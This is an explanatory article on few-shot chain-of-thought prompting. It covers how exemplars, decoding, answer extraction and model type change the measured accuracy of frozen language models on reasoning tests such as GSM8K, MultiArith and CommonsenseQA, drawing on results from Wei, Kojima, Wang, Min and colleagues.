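# Few-shot chain-of-thought exemplars and the measured capability of frozen language models

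## Exemplars, frozen models and how a score is produced

In few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, a language model is given a handful of solved examples, each with its reasoning written out, followed by the question to answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and tested it on large models from Google and OpenAI. Without retraining, the largest models scored far higher on several reasoning tests than they had with ordinary question-and-answer examples. The same model can therefore get quite different scores on the same test depending on the prompt, which makes it harder to treat a score as a measure of what the model can do.

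### How a language model continues text

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, which training sets. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. A program picks a token, appends it, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats this until it meets a stop signal or a length limit. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the process as generating text conditional on a prefix, and the prefix is what people call the prompt. For a prompt $p$ and a reply made of tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$:

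$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid p)=\prod_{k=1}^{n} P(t_k \mid p,\,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

Each factor depends on the whole prompt, so changing the prompt changes the probabilities even though the weights stay fixed. Each factor also depends on the tokens already produced. Once a model has written "23 − 20 = 3", it computes every later token from text that contains the 3. This is the basic reason it can matter whether the reasoning comes before the answer.

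In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested their model GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, without changing those weights. The usual practice until then was fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights on thousands of labelled examples of the task. They instead put an instruction, some examples, or both into the prompt and let the model complete the next case by predicting what follows. They called this in-context learning. On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with an instruction alone, 68.0 percent with one example and 71.2 percent with as many examples as its input could hold.

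A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed throughout a test. Exemplars are the solved examples in the prompt, and an exemplar's rationale is the written reasoning between its question and answer. "Learning" is a slightly misleading word for how the model uses exemplars, because it retains nothing from them once the prompt is gone. Brown and colleagues did not settle whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one it met in training. Huang and Chang (2022) argue in their survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, that prompting can draw out a model's reasoning or put it to better use but does not improve the model's own capabilities, because the weights do not change. On that view, when a change of exemplars raises a score, the increase reflects a change in the measurement and shows how far the earlier measurement fell short.

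### One question in four forms

Wei and colleagues illustrate their method by asking how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The answer is 9. Their exemplar is a problem about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. Researchers commonly put the cafeteria question to a model in four ways.

| Form | Text before the question | Text after the question |
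|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, no exemplars | None | "The answer is" |
| Direct prompting with exemplars | Roger's problem, then "The answer is 11." | An empty space for the answer |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | None | "Let's think step by step." |
| Few-shot chain of thought | Roger's problem, then "He starts with 5. Two cans of 3 hold 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11." | An empty space for the answer |

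In practice, a prompt contains several exemplars. Wei and colleagues wrote eight for most of their arithmetic tests. In their illustration, the model gives the wrong answer, 27, when the exemplar shows only an answer. When the exemplar also includes a rationale, the model subtracts 20 from 23 to get 3, adds 6, and answers 9.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the third form, which needs two runs of the model. The first run produces the reasoning. The program then joins the question, the reasoning and a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the second run completes that phrase. Exemplars make the second run unnecessary because they all end in the same words, and a model that continues the pattern will end its reply that way too. So an exemplar with a rationale gives the model both a sample of reasoning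 and a layout for the answer, and either might contribute to a higher score.

### From prompt to mark

To ask the cafeteria question in few-shot chain-of-thought form, the test program pastes the exemplars and the question into one text and passes it to the model. The model returns its probabilities for the next token. Under greedy decoding, the simplest procedure, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same reply every time. Kojima and colleagues cut most replies off at 128 tokens. For most of their models, they also stopped the run when "Q:" appeared, because a model can otherwise go on to write and answer another question.

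Suppose the reply ends with "3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9." A second program then finds the answer in the text, a step called answer extraction. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, took the first number after the words "The answer is". Kojima and colleagues did the same for prompts with exemplars, but if the phrase was missing, their program searched backwards from the end of the reply for something in the right format. The program records a 1 if the extracted answer matches the answer sheet, as 9 does here, and a 0 otherwise.

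The score depends only on the final answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) labelled model solutions this way in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and they point out that some reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. A rule that looks only for digits would also mark a correct reply wrong if it ended with the word "nine". Given the reply "probably 375 and 376", the rule of Kojima and colleagues would take 375 and ignore the rest.

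Harder mathematics needs a more elaborate scoring rule. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) put the final answer inside a box command in the typesetting language LaTeX. Their program extracts the answer from the box, ignores spaces, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models after the first stage, warns that scores can fall sharply when a model's way of writing doesn't match the format a test expects, and judges that evaluations without this problem are quite rare.

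### The tests that recur

Most experiments on exemplars draw on a small stock of tests.

- **GSM8K**: grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, written by people for Cobbe and colleagues; the test portion has 1,319 questions.
- **MATH**: 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, which Hendrycks and colleagues graded in five levels of difficulty.
- **MultiArith**: 600 arithmetic word problems, each combining two kinds of operation, which Roy and Roth (2016), in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, took from a website of school worksheets.
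- **CommonsenseQA**: 12,247 multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, which Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, had crowd workers write so that prior knowledge is often necessary.
- **StrategyQA**: yes-or-no questions whose steps the wording leaves implicit, presented in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021); the title is one of the questions, and *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) puts the average at about 2.93 reasoning steps.
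- **Coin flip**: a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others do not, and the model has to state whether it still shows heads; Wei and colleagues devised the task.
- **Last-letter concatenation**: the model has to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn"; this too comes from Wei and colleagues.

Random guessing gets about half the questions right on a yes-or-no test with balanced answers, a fifth on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and almost none on tests where the answer is a number.

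### Accuracy as a function of four things

It is now possible to write down what a score is. Fix a test with $N$ questions $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$. Let $M$ be the frozen model and $E$ the exemplar set, which takes in the rationales, their order and any instruction around them, and which may be empty. Let $d$ be the decoding procedure, the method of getting text out of the model's probabilities, and $s$ the scoring rule, which extracts an answer and returns 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not. Then

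$$\mathrm{acc}(M,E,d,s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s\big(d(M,E,x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The statement that a model "gets 57 percent on GSM8K" specifies only the first of the four arguments, although the score depends on all of them. Holding $E$, $d$ and $s$ the same for two models may still favour one of them because, as Lambert notes, strong models can work with several answer formats but each generally does best in one.

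Answer extraction alone can change a score by tens of points. Kojima and colleagues ran OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on StrategyQA without exemplars and varied only the phrase that draws out the final answer, which they treat as part of answer extraction. Under direct prompting, the model scored 12.7 percent with "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3 percent with "The answer is". The first score is far below guessing, which suggests that many replies contained no readable yes or no, rather than that the model was reliably wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 54.8 percent with the first phrase and 52.3 percent with the second. Reasoning therefore seems to raise the StrategyQA score by 42 points under the first phrase and lower it by 2 under the second. On the coin-flip task, the same change of phrase moved the direct score from 12.8 to 53.8 percent, but reasoning improved the score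 with either phrase, reaching 91.4 percent with one and 87.8 percent with the other.

Scores also contain statistical noise. A score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points on a test of 1,319 questions, and about 2 points on the 600 questions of MultiArith. Testing two prompts on the same questions allows a somewhat more precise comparison, but a one-point difference between exemplar sets is seldom good evidence that one is better.

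### Taking one answer or taking a vote

The decoding procedure $d$ can make as large a difference as any exemplar. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, and this need not lead to the most probable answer. A model can reach 9 by many differently worded routes, each of them improbable taken singly. What one would like to know is the total probability of all the routes $r$ that end in a given answer $a$:

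$$P(a \mid p)=\sum_{r} P(r,a \mid p)$$

Nobody can add up every possible text, but sampling gives an estimate. In sampling, the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so that repeated runs produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls the spread: the lower it is, the more the draws concentrate on the likeliest tokens, and at zero sampling becomes greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues proposed to sample many reasoned replies to the same question, extract the answer $a_i$ from each of the $m$ replies, and keep the most frequent one:

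$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)$$

Wang and colleagues named this method self-consistency. Suppose that of ten sampled replies to the cafeteria question, four end in 9, three in 3 (the reasoning left out the purchase), two in 29 (it left out the lunch) and one in 49 (it added everything up). The vote returns 9, although six of the ten replies are wrong, because the errors are spread over several answers. Wang and colleagues conjecture that correct lines of reasoning generally agree on their result more often than faulty ones do. If a wrong answer is the most common one, the vote returns that answer instead.

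They tested the idea on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, using the eight arithmetic exemplars of Wei and colleagues. Greedy decoding scored 56.5 percent on GSM8K, while a vote over 40 samples scored 74.4 percent, averaged over ten repetitions. The model and exemplars were the same in both conditions, so the 18-point gain comes from $d$. When they weighted each reply by its raw probability instead of counting all replies equally, accuracy was only 59.9 percent, presumably because the probability of a text shrinks with every added token, so short replies outweigh long ones. Adjusting for length raised accuracy to 74.1 percent. The method needs forty replies where greedy decoding needs one, and it requires answers that a program can compare.

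### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The remaining argument is $M$, whose kind of training matters as much as its size. A base model has learned only to predict text. Lambert gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the text should end after the answer. For such a model, the exemplars have the basic function of showing that the text is a series of questions with short answers.

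An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests paired with suitable responses, and will usually answer a question asked on its own. The early experiments used both base models, such as PaLM, and instruction-tuned models, such as text-davinci-002. Reasoning models, which became common around the start of 2025, have also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. This training mostly uses problems whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, reasoning models produce a long chain of thought before every answer and no longer need the phrase "think step by step".

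Most published results on exemplars date from 2022 and 2023 and concern models that newer ones have surpassed. Current models reason at length without being prompted to, and an effect measured on PaLM or GPT-3 may be much smaller or absent in them.

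## The first few-shot chain-of-thought experiments

Before 2022, researchers who wanted a language model to write out its reasoning generally trained it to do so. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written solutions and trained a model to write a solution before choosing an option. Standard neural networks of the time did no better than guessing on these problems, and the new model roughly doubled their accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues later fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on the written solutions in GSM8K, and it solved 20.6 percent of the test questions, compared with 5.2 percent when they fine-tuned it to give only the final answer.

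In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested why writing the steps should help. A Transformer, the kind of network behind all these models, performs a fixed amount of computation before each token, so a model that answers immediately must fit the whole calculation into that amount, however hard the problem is. Writing intermediate results into what Nye and colleagues called a scratchpad gives the model more computation for longer problems and lets it refer back to those results.

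Most of Nye and colleagues' experiments involved training, but a few used a frozen model with 137 billion weights. Given four solved examples of evaluating a polynomial, the model got 8.8 percent right when the examples showed only answers and 20.1 percent when they showed the value of each term. In another test, the model had to predict the output of short Python programs. Examples that traced the program line by line raised the score from 11 to 26.5 percent, but only after Nye and colleagues relaxed the scoring rule. Under the original rule the score was roughly zero, because the model kept storing the result under a different variable name from the one the rule checked. Users had also been getting GPT-3 to work in steps without any training. An early example is *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

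### Eight exemplars and five families of models

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues combined written reasoning with few-shot prompting. Training on rationales requires thousands of them, and good ones are expensive to write, but a prompt needs only a handful. Reasoning in ordinary language also suits almost any question people can talk through, unlike a scratchpad designed for one kind of calculation.

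Wei and colleagues' eight arithmetic exemplars are very simple. One asks how many cars are in a car park if there are already 3 and 2 more arrive, and its rationale restates the two numbers and adds them. None needs more than about two steps, while GSM8K questions need up to eight, so the model can't solve the test by copying a solution from the prompt. Wei and colleagues did not tune the wording, and they used the same eight exemplars for every arithmetic test except AQuA, Ling and colleagues' collection, which needed four exemplars of its own because it is multiple-choice. For comparison, they gave the models the same questions and answers without the rationales. They used greedy decoding throughout.

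The first version of the paper covered only LaMDA, a family of Google models built for dialogue. Later versions added PaLM, then GPT-3, and finally Google's UL2 and OpenAI's Codex, which OpenAI had trained on computer code. The GPT-3 models were instruction-tuned versions whose sizes Wei and colleagues inferred, the largest being text-davinci-002. Their scores on GSM8K, in percent, were:

| Model | Weights | Exemplars without rationales | Exemplars with rationales |
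|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
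| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The previous best score on GSM8K was 55 percent, from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the training problems and a second model trained to pick the best of its solutions. PaLM scored slightly higher with eight exemplars and no training on the task, and Codex scored higher still.

The gains were largest on hard problems. On single-step arithmetic questions, PaLM scored 94.1 percent with or without rationales, and GPT-3 fell slightly with them, from 90.9 to 88.8 percent. Rationales also helped models answer questions longer than any in the prompt. Given exemplars with rationales for joining the last letters of two-word names, the largest PaLM model scored 94.8 percent on three-word names and 63.0 percent on four-word names. It failed on these longer names when the exemplars had no rationales.

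Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions that the largest LaMDA model had answered correctly and found sound reasoning in all but one or two. That is reassuring for tests with numerical answers, where correct guesses are rare, but they caution that a model can much more easily be right for the wrong reason on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. They also read 50 wrong solutions, of which just under half needed only a small repair, such as a corrected calculation or one added step. The rest contained serious misunderstandings or incoherent reasoning.

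### The apparent threshold at 100 billion weights

On GSM8K, adding rationales to the exemplars lowered the score of every model with fewer than 10 billion weights. Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only at around 100 billion weights, and called it an emergent ability, meaning one that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. They often failed even at joining the last letters of the words in a name, where the exemplars show the whole procedure and the model only has to repeat it with a new name. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM got fewer than one in five right. Some replies repeated themselves or never reached an answer that the scoring program could read. Such replies may explain part of the drop below direct prompting, since a model that answers immediately has less opportunity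 to produce them.

To learn how model size helps, Wei and colleagues sorted 45 errors made by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model. Twenty answers misinterpreted the question, 18 left out a step, and 7 had other errors. The 540-billion-parameter model corrected a substantial share of each kind. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The larger one converted the length to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8.

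Wei and colleagues' own results suggest that 100 billion weights was not a sharp boundary. With chain-of-thought exemplars, the 62-billion-weight PaLM model's GSM8K score tripled, and its MultiArith score rose from 7.3 to 73.7 percent. LaMDA with 68 billion weights gained only 2.5 points on GSM8K. Since the two models are nearly the same size, something other than size must matter, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that size is often confounded with factors such as training compute.

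The threshold doesn't hold for later small models. Developers now train models with fewer than 10 billion weights on far more text, including many worked solutions, and these models write coherent reasoning and solve most GSM8K questions. The 2022 finding therefore applies to the models and training methods of that period and doesn't establish a minimum size for chain-of-thought reasoning.

### Three controls

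A rationale simultaneously makes a reply longer, adds an equation, and brings up relevant facts. Wei and colleagues therefore tried three altered kinds of exemplar, each keeping one of these features and dropping the rest of the reasoning. The table gives the largest LaMDA model's scores in percent. ASDiv and MAWPS are collections of word problems, mostly easier than those in GSM8K.

| Exemplars contain | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin flip |
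|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 45.9 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 39.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 38.6 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 46.6 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

Wei and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps only because it leads the model to write down the right equation, by prompting the model to write only an equation before the answer. For easy problems, this explanation is largely correct. The equation alone produced almost the whole gain on ASDiv and about half of it on MAWPS. It produced no gain on GSM8K, which they attribute to the difficulty of turning a complicated story into an equation in one step.

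Their example shows another problem with the equation-only control. A player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a game and 25 percent more in the next 20, and the model must find the total. When restricted to an equation, it wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. The equation is wrong because it takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points, although it actually equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. The model therefore made one mistake in translating the story and another in calculating. A single equation forces the model to evaluate a compound expression in one step, whereas a rationale splits it up, so the control does not establish that words themselves are necessary. A series of short equations might have done better than one long one.

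Nye and colleagues had pointed out that more tokens mean more computation, which alone might explain the improvement. One experiment tested this by replacing the reasoning in each exemplar with a row of dots, as many as the characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. LaMDA's scores stayed close to those of direct prompting on every test in the table, so the additional tokens alone were not enough to produce the improvement.

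The result leaves open whether additional computation is necessary for the benefit. A full rationale is usually much longer than an equation, so the dots provided less additional computation than the reasoning did. The model also cannot record intermediate results in dots, so the control removes the numbers as well as the words.

The finding does not hold for all models either. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that meaningless filler tokens can match chain of thought on certain tasks, although two commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from them on common tests. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested a newer model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, on mathematics problems that it had to answer immediately, without reasoning. Filler text such as a string of counting numbers raised its score from 45 to 51 percent, a modest gain compared with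 those from written reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) traced hidden computation over filler tokens inside two open-weight models.

One control placed each exemplar's full rationale after its answer, to test whether rationales help merely by making relevant knowledge easier for the model to use. If so, their position should not matter much. The prompt contained the same text, but the model now gave its answer before reasoning about it. The gain disappeared on every test in the table, and the last-letter score dropped to zero.

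This shows that reading the rationales in the exemplars is not enough, and that the model has to write its own reasoning before it answers. But that reasoning may still work partly by recalling facts. One of the commonsense tests asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. When the sentence said a footballer was out at third base, LaMDA first wrote which sport he plays and which sport the phrase belongs to. It scored 85.8 percent on this test when it reasoned before answering, 63.0 percent when it reasoned afterward, and 59.5 percent when it gave no reasoning. Recalling the player's sport seems to help because LaMDA writes it down early enough to affect the answer.

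LaMDA's GSM8K results alone are weak evidence for the controls, because its scores were so low that prompts could differ only slightly. The results on the last-letter and coin-flip tasks are much clearer. Wei and colleagues also ran the controls on GSM8K with the largest PaLM model and drew the same conclusions. In separate checks, chain-of-thought prompting generally still beat direct prompting when other people wrote the rationales or the exemplars were reordered.

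### "Let's think step by step"

All of these experiments used exemplars, so they could not show whether a model needs examples of reasoning to reason. In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues replaced the exemplars with the instruction "Let's think step by step" and ran the model a second time to extract the final answer.

The instruction raised text-davinci-002's score from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K. It raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K from 12.5 to 43.0 percent. As with exemplars, the gain depended on how hard the problems were. On two sets of simple arithmetic questions, the instruction made little difference or slightly lowered the score.

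All twelve tests used the same sentence, but the phrase that opened the second run varied with the answer format, asking for a numeral in one test and a letter from A to E in another. This slight tailoring hardly mattered on arithmetic, since a generic phrase gave 40.5 percent on GSM8K and 79.3 percent on MultiArith.

An instruction might also help simply because it adds some text. Kojima and colleagues checked this by comparing 16 templates on MultiArith, nine that encourage reasoning, four that discourage or misdirect it, and three that have nothing to do with it. A selection:

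| Template | Kind | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | encouraging | 78.7 |
| First, | encouraging | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | encouraging | 74.5 |
| Let's think | encouraging | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | encouraging | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3 |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5 |
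| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1 |
| No template | – | 17.7 |

Every template that encouraged reasoning beat the score without a template by a wide margin, and none of the others beat it by more than about a point, so the model responded at least roughly to the meaning of the text. Scores among the encouraging templates still varied by 33 points, and shortening "Let's think step by step" to "Let's think" lowered the score by 21. The full sentence beat the single word "First," by only 1.4 points, which is within the noise on 600 questions.

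Exemplars still gave better results than the instruction. Kojima and colleagues reran text-davinci-002 with the eight exemplars of Wei and colleagues and got 93.0 percent on MultiArith, 14 points more than with the instruction alone. When they sorted the errors, they found that without exemplars the model sometimes kept calculating after reaching the right answer. One problem has 15 people at a restaurant where adults pay 5 dollars and the 8 children eat free. The model found 35 dollars for the 7 adults, then added the 8 children and answered 43. Such unnecessary steps accounted for 10 percent of errors without exemplars and 2.4 percent with them. Miscalculation made up a larger share of errors with exemplars than without, often when the model combined three numbers in one expression.

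### Four scores for one model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, set the results for text-davinci-002 side by side. They took the scores without exemplars from Kojima and colleagues and those with exemplars from Wei and colleagues, and did not rerun them. On GSM8K, in percent:

| | No exemplars | Eight exemplars |
|---|---|---|
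| Direct prompting | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Chain of thought | 40.7 | 46.9 |

The numbers in the table come from slightly different setups, so differences of a point or two mean little. The generic answer phrase gave the 12.5 percent, while the phrase specifying a numeral gave 10.4 percent. Kojima and colleagues got 48.7 percent when they ran few-shot chain of thought themselves, compared with the 46.9 percent that Wei and colleagues got.

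Reasoning adds 28 points without exemplars and 31 with them, while exemplars add 3 points to direct prompting and 6 to chain of thought. For this model and test, most of the benefit of few-shot chain-of-thought prompting comes from getting the model to reason at all, which a short instruction can do. A tester who used only direct prompting would have measured about a third of the score the model could reach, and adding exemplars without rationales would barely have raised it.

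The advantage of exemplars over the instruction varies by model. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3, a base model, on MultiArith. It scored 3.3 percent with direct prompting, 19.0 percent with the instruction and 44.3 percent with eight chain-of-thought exemplars. The exemplars thus scored 25 points higher than the instruction, compared with 14 points higher for text-davinci-002. The larger gap is consistent with base models depending more on exemplars.

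### A test on which rationales lowered the score

On CommonsenseQA, adding rationales to the exemplars reduced text-davinci-002's score from 79.5 to 73.5 percent. The test has more than a thousand questions, so a six-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Codex's score also fell, from 82.3 to 77.9 percent, while the largest PaLM model's rose from 78.1 to 79.9 percent.

Badly written rationales cannot be the whole cause, because accuracy also fell without any exemplars. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy from 68.8 to 64.6 percent with one answer phrase and from 72.6 to 64.0 percent with the other. Kojima and colleagues read some of the replies and found that the reasoning was often sensible even when the answer was wrong. Asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be found, the model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room, which is in a house,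 and so answered "house". The labeled answer was "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered directly. In other replies, it argued that several options were acceptable and could not settle on one.

CommonsenseQA questions ask for the most natural association among five plausible ones, with no chain of steps to work through. This fits Wei and colleagues' view that chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the problem is hard and has several steps, the model is large, and direct prompting improves little with model size. They also wrote that direct prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The CommonsenseQA result shows that chain-of-thought prompting can also understate a model's ability, since an evaluator who always included rationales would have reported 73.5 percent for a model that could reach at least 79.5 percent without them.

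## What a model takes from a worked example

An exemplar with a rationale gives a model four kinds of information. The problem about Roger's tennis balls shows the format of a reply, which ends with "The answer is" and a number. It puts sentences and sums before that number, which signals the model to reason first. It also demonstrates a method, breaking a story into steps, and contains facts, such as 5 + 6 = 11. The controls of Wei and colleagues showed that the model must write its own reasoning before answering, but they did not separate these four kinds of information. Later experiments did so by corrupting one part of the exemplars, keeping the rest, and measuring how far the score fell.

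What a model takes from a worked example affects how to interpret its score. If exemplars mainly supply a format and a signal, a low score without them is weak evidence of what the model can do. If they supply a method the model lacks, part of the higher score with them is due to whoever wrote the prompt.

### Wrong labels in classification

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, studied exemplars without rationales. Their 26 datasets were all classification or multiple-choice tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Each prompt usually held 16 exemplars, and they replaced every correct label with one drawn at random from the permitted set. They tested six models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3, and scored each with two methods. The "direct" method picks the most probable label given the input, and the "channel" method picks the label that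 makes the input most probable.

Across these twelve combinations, random labels generally lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Models kept much of the benefit of exemplars even when every label was wrong. GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, kept 97 percent of its gain on multiple-choice tasks but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

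Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the combinations they tried. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under direct scoring, but by at most 2 under channel scoring, where the model does not have to produce the label. When the exemplars contained only inputs or only labels, scores were about the same as with no exemplars, or lower.

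The exemplars in these experiments seem to help by showing the model what kind of text to expect, what the possible answers are, and that each input goes with one answer. They cannot help by making answers readable to the scoring program, as they can on GSM8K, because the program here compares only the permitted labels. Min and colleagues infer that the model learned in training to associate a favourable review with the word "positive", for example, and that exemplars let it use the association.

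Their averages hide some larger effects, such as GPT-J's loss of nearly 14 points with random labels on a dataset of financial phrases. They also cite later work in which reversing the labels, for example by marking every positive as negative, substantially lowered classification scores. Reversed labels follow a consistent rule that random labels lack, so a model whose scores barely change with random labels may still use the labels it is given.

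### Exemplars from another test

Kojima and colleagues tried separating format from content in chain-of-thought prompts. They took exemplars with rationales from CommonsenseQA and used them on two mathematics tests. AQuA is multiple-choice, like CommonsenseQA, while MultiArith wants a number. The scores for text-davinci-002, in percent, were:

| Prompt | AQuA | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, no exemplars | 22.4 | 17.7 |
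| CommonsenseQA exemplars with rationales | 31.9 | 27.0 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 33.5 | 78.7 |
| Mathematics exemplars with rationales | 39.0 | 88.2 |

Kojima and colleagues conclude that the borrowed exemplars helped much more where the answer format matched, and that models use exemplars mostly to pick up a repeated format. The evidence for this is weak, because the gains are almost identical in points, 9.5 on AQuA, where the format matched, and 9.3 on MultiArith. The contrast appears only when one divides each gain by the gain from mathematics exemplars, which gives 57 percent for AQuA and 13 percent for MultiArith. Those shares differ so much because reasoning helps far more on MultiArith. AQuA also has only 254 questions, so each of its scores has a standard error of about 3 points.

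Unsuitable exemplars can do a lot of harm. On MultiArith, the model scored 27.0 percent with borrowed exemplars and 78.7 percent with a single sentence of instruction instead. The borrowed exemplars contained reasoning, so including reasoning is not always enough. A reader cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model reasoned badly, reasoned too briefly, or ended with a letter where the scoring program needed a number.

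### Invalid rationales

If a model learns a method from exemplars, it should learn a bad method from rationales with bad reasoning. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this on 800 GSM8K questions in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They rewrote the rationales in the eight arithmetic exemplars of Wei and colleagues so that the steps no longer solved the problem.

In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A valid rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. An invalid one subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts 6, which appears nowhere in the problem, to get 39.

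With invalid rationales in the exemplars, text-davinci-002 scored 39.5 percent, compared with 48.5 percent with valid rationales and 15.4 percent with none. When it answered correctly, its reasoning was almost always sound, so it had evidently not adopted the faulty reasoning in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues report that the prompt with invalid rationales keeps over 80 percent of the performance achieved with valid ones. It keeps 73 percent of the improvement that valid rationales bring. They also argue that the two prompts probably do not differ systematically, but their own counts suggest otherwise. On 196 questions, only one of the two prompts led to a correct answer, the valid one in 134 cases and the invalid one in 62. Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split, so valid reasoning does help, though less than one would expect.

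The invalid rationales are also less flawed than their name suggests. They start from the numbers in the question and stay on its subject. Every calculation is arithmetically correct, and the last one produces the exemplar's answer, which is correct in seven of the eight exemplars.

### Relevance and order

Wang and colleagues then damaged the features that the invalid rationales had kept, relevance and order. They separated each rationale's numbers and equations from the words around them. To destroy relevance, they swapped in random numbers, or words from the solution to another problem, so a question about chocolates might be followed by a calculation about the length of Patricia's hair. To destroy order, they shuffled the numbers or the phrases within a rationale. The table gives GSM8K scores in percent for four models, including text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model, and Flan-PaLM,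 Google's instruction-tuned version of PaLM.

| Rationales in the exemplars | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 65.8 |
| Words out of order | 25.8 | 41.9 | 21.9 | 63.9 |
| Both out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
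| Numbers irrelevant | 27.5 | 47.2 | 21.2 | 64.6 |
| Words irrelevant | 32.8 | 51.8 | 20.4 | 64.9 |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

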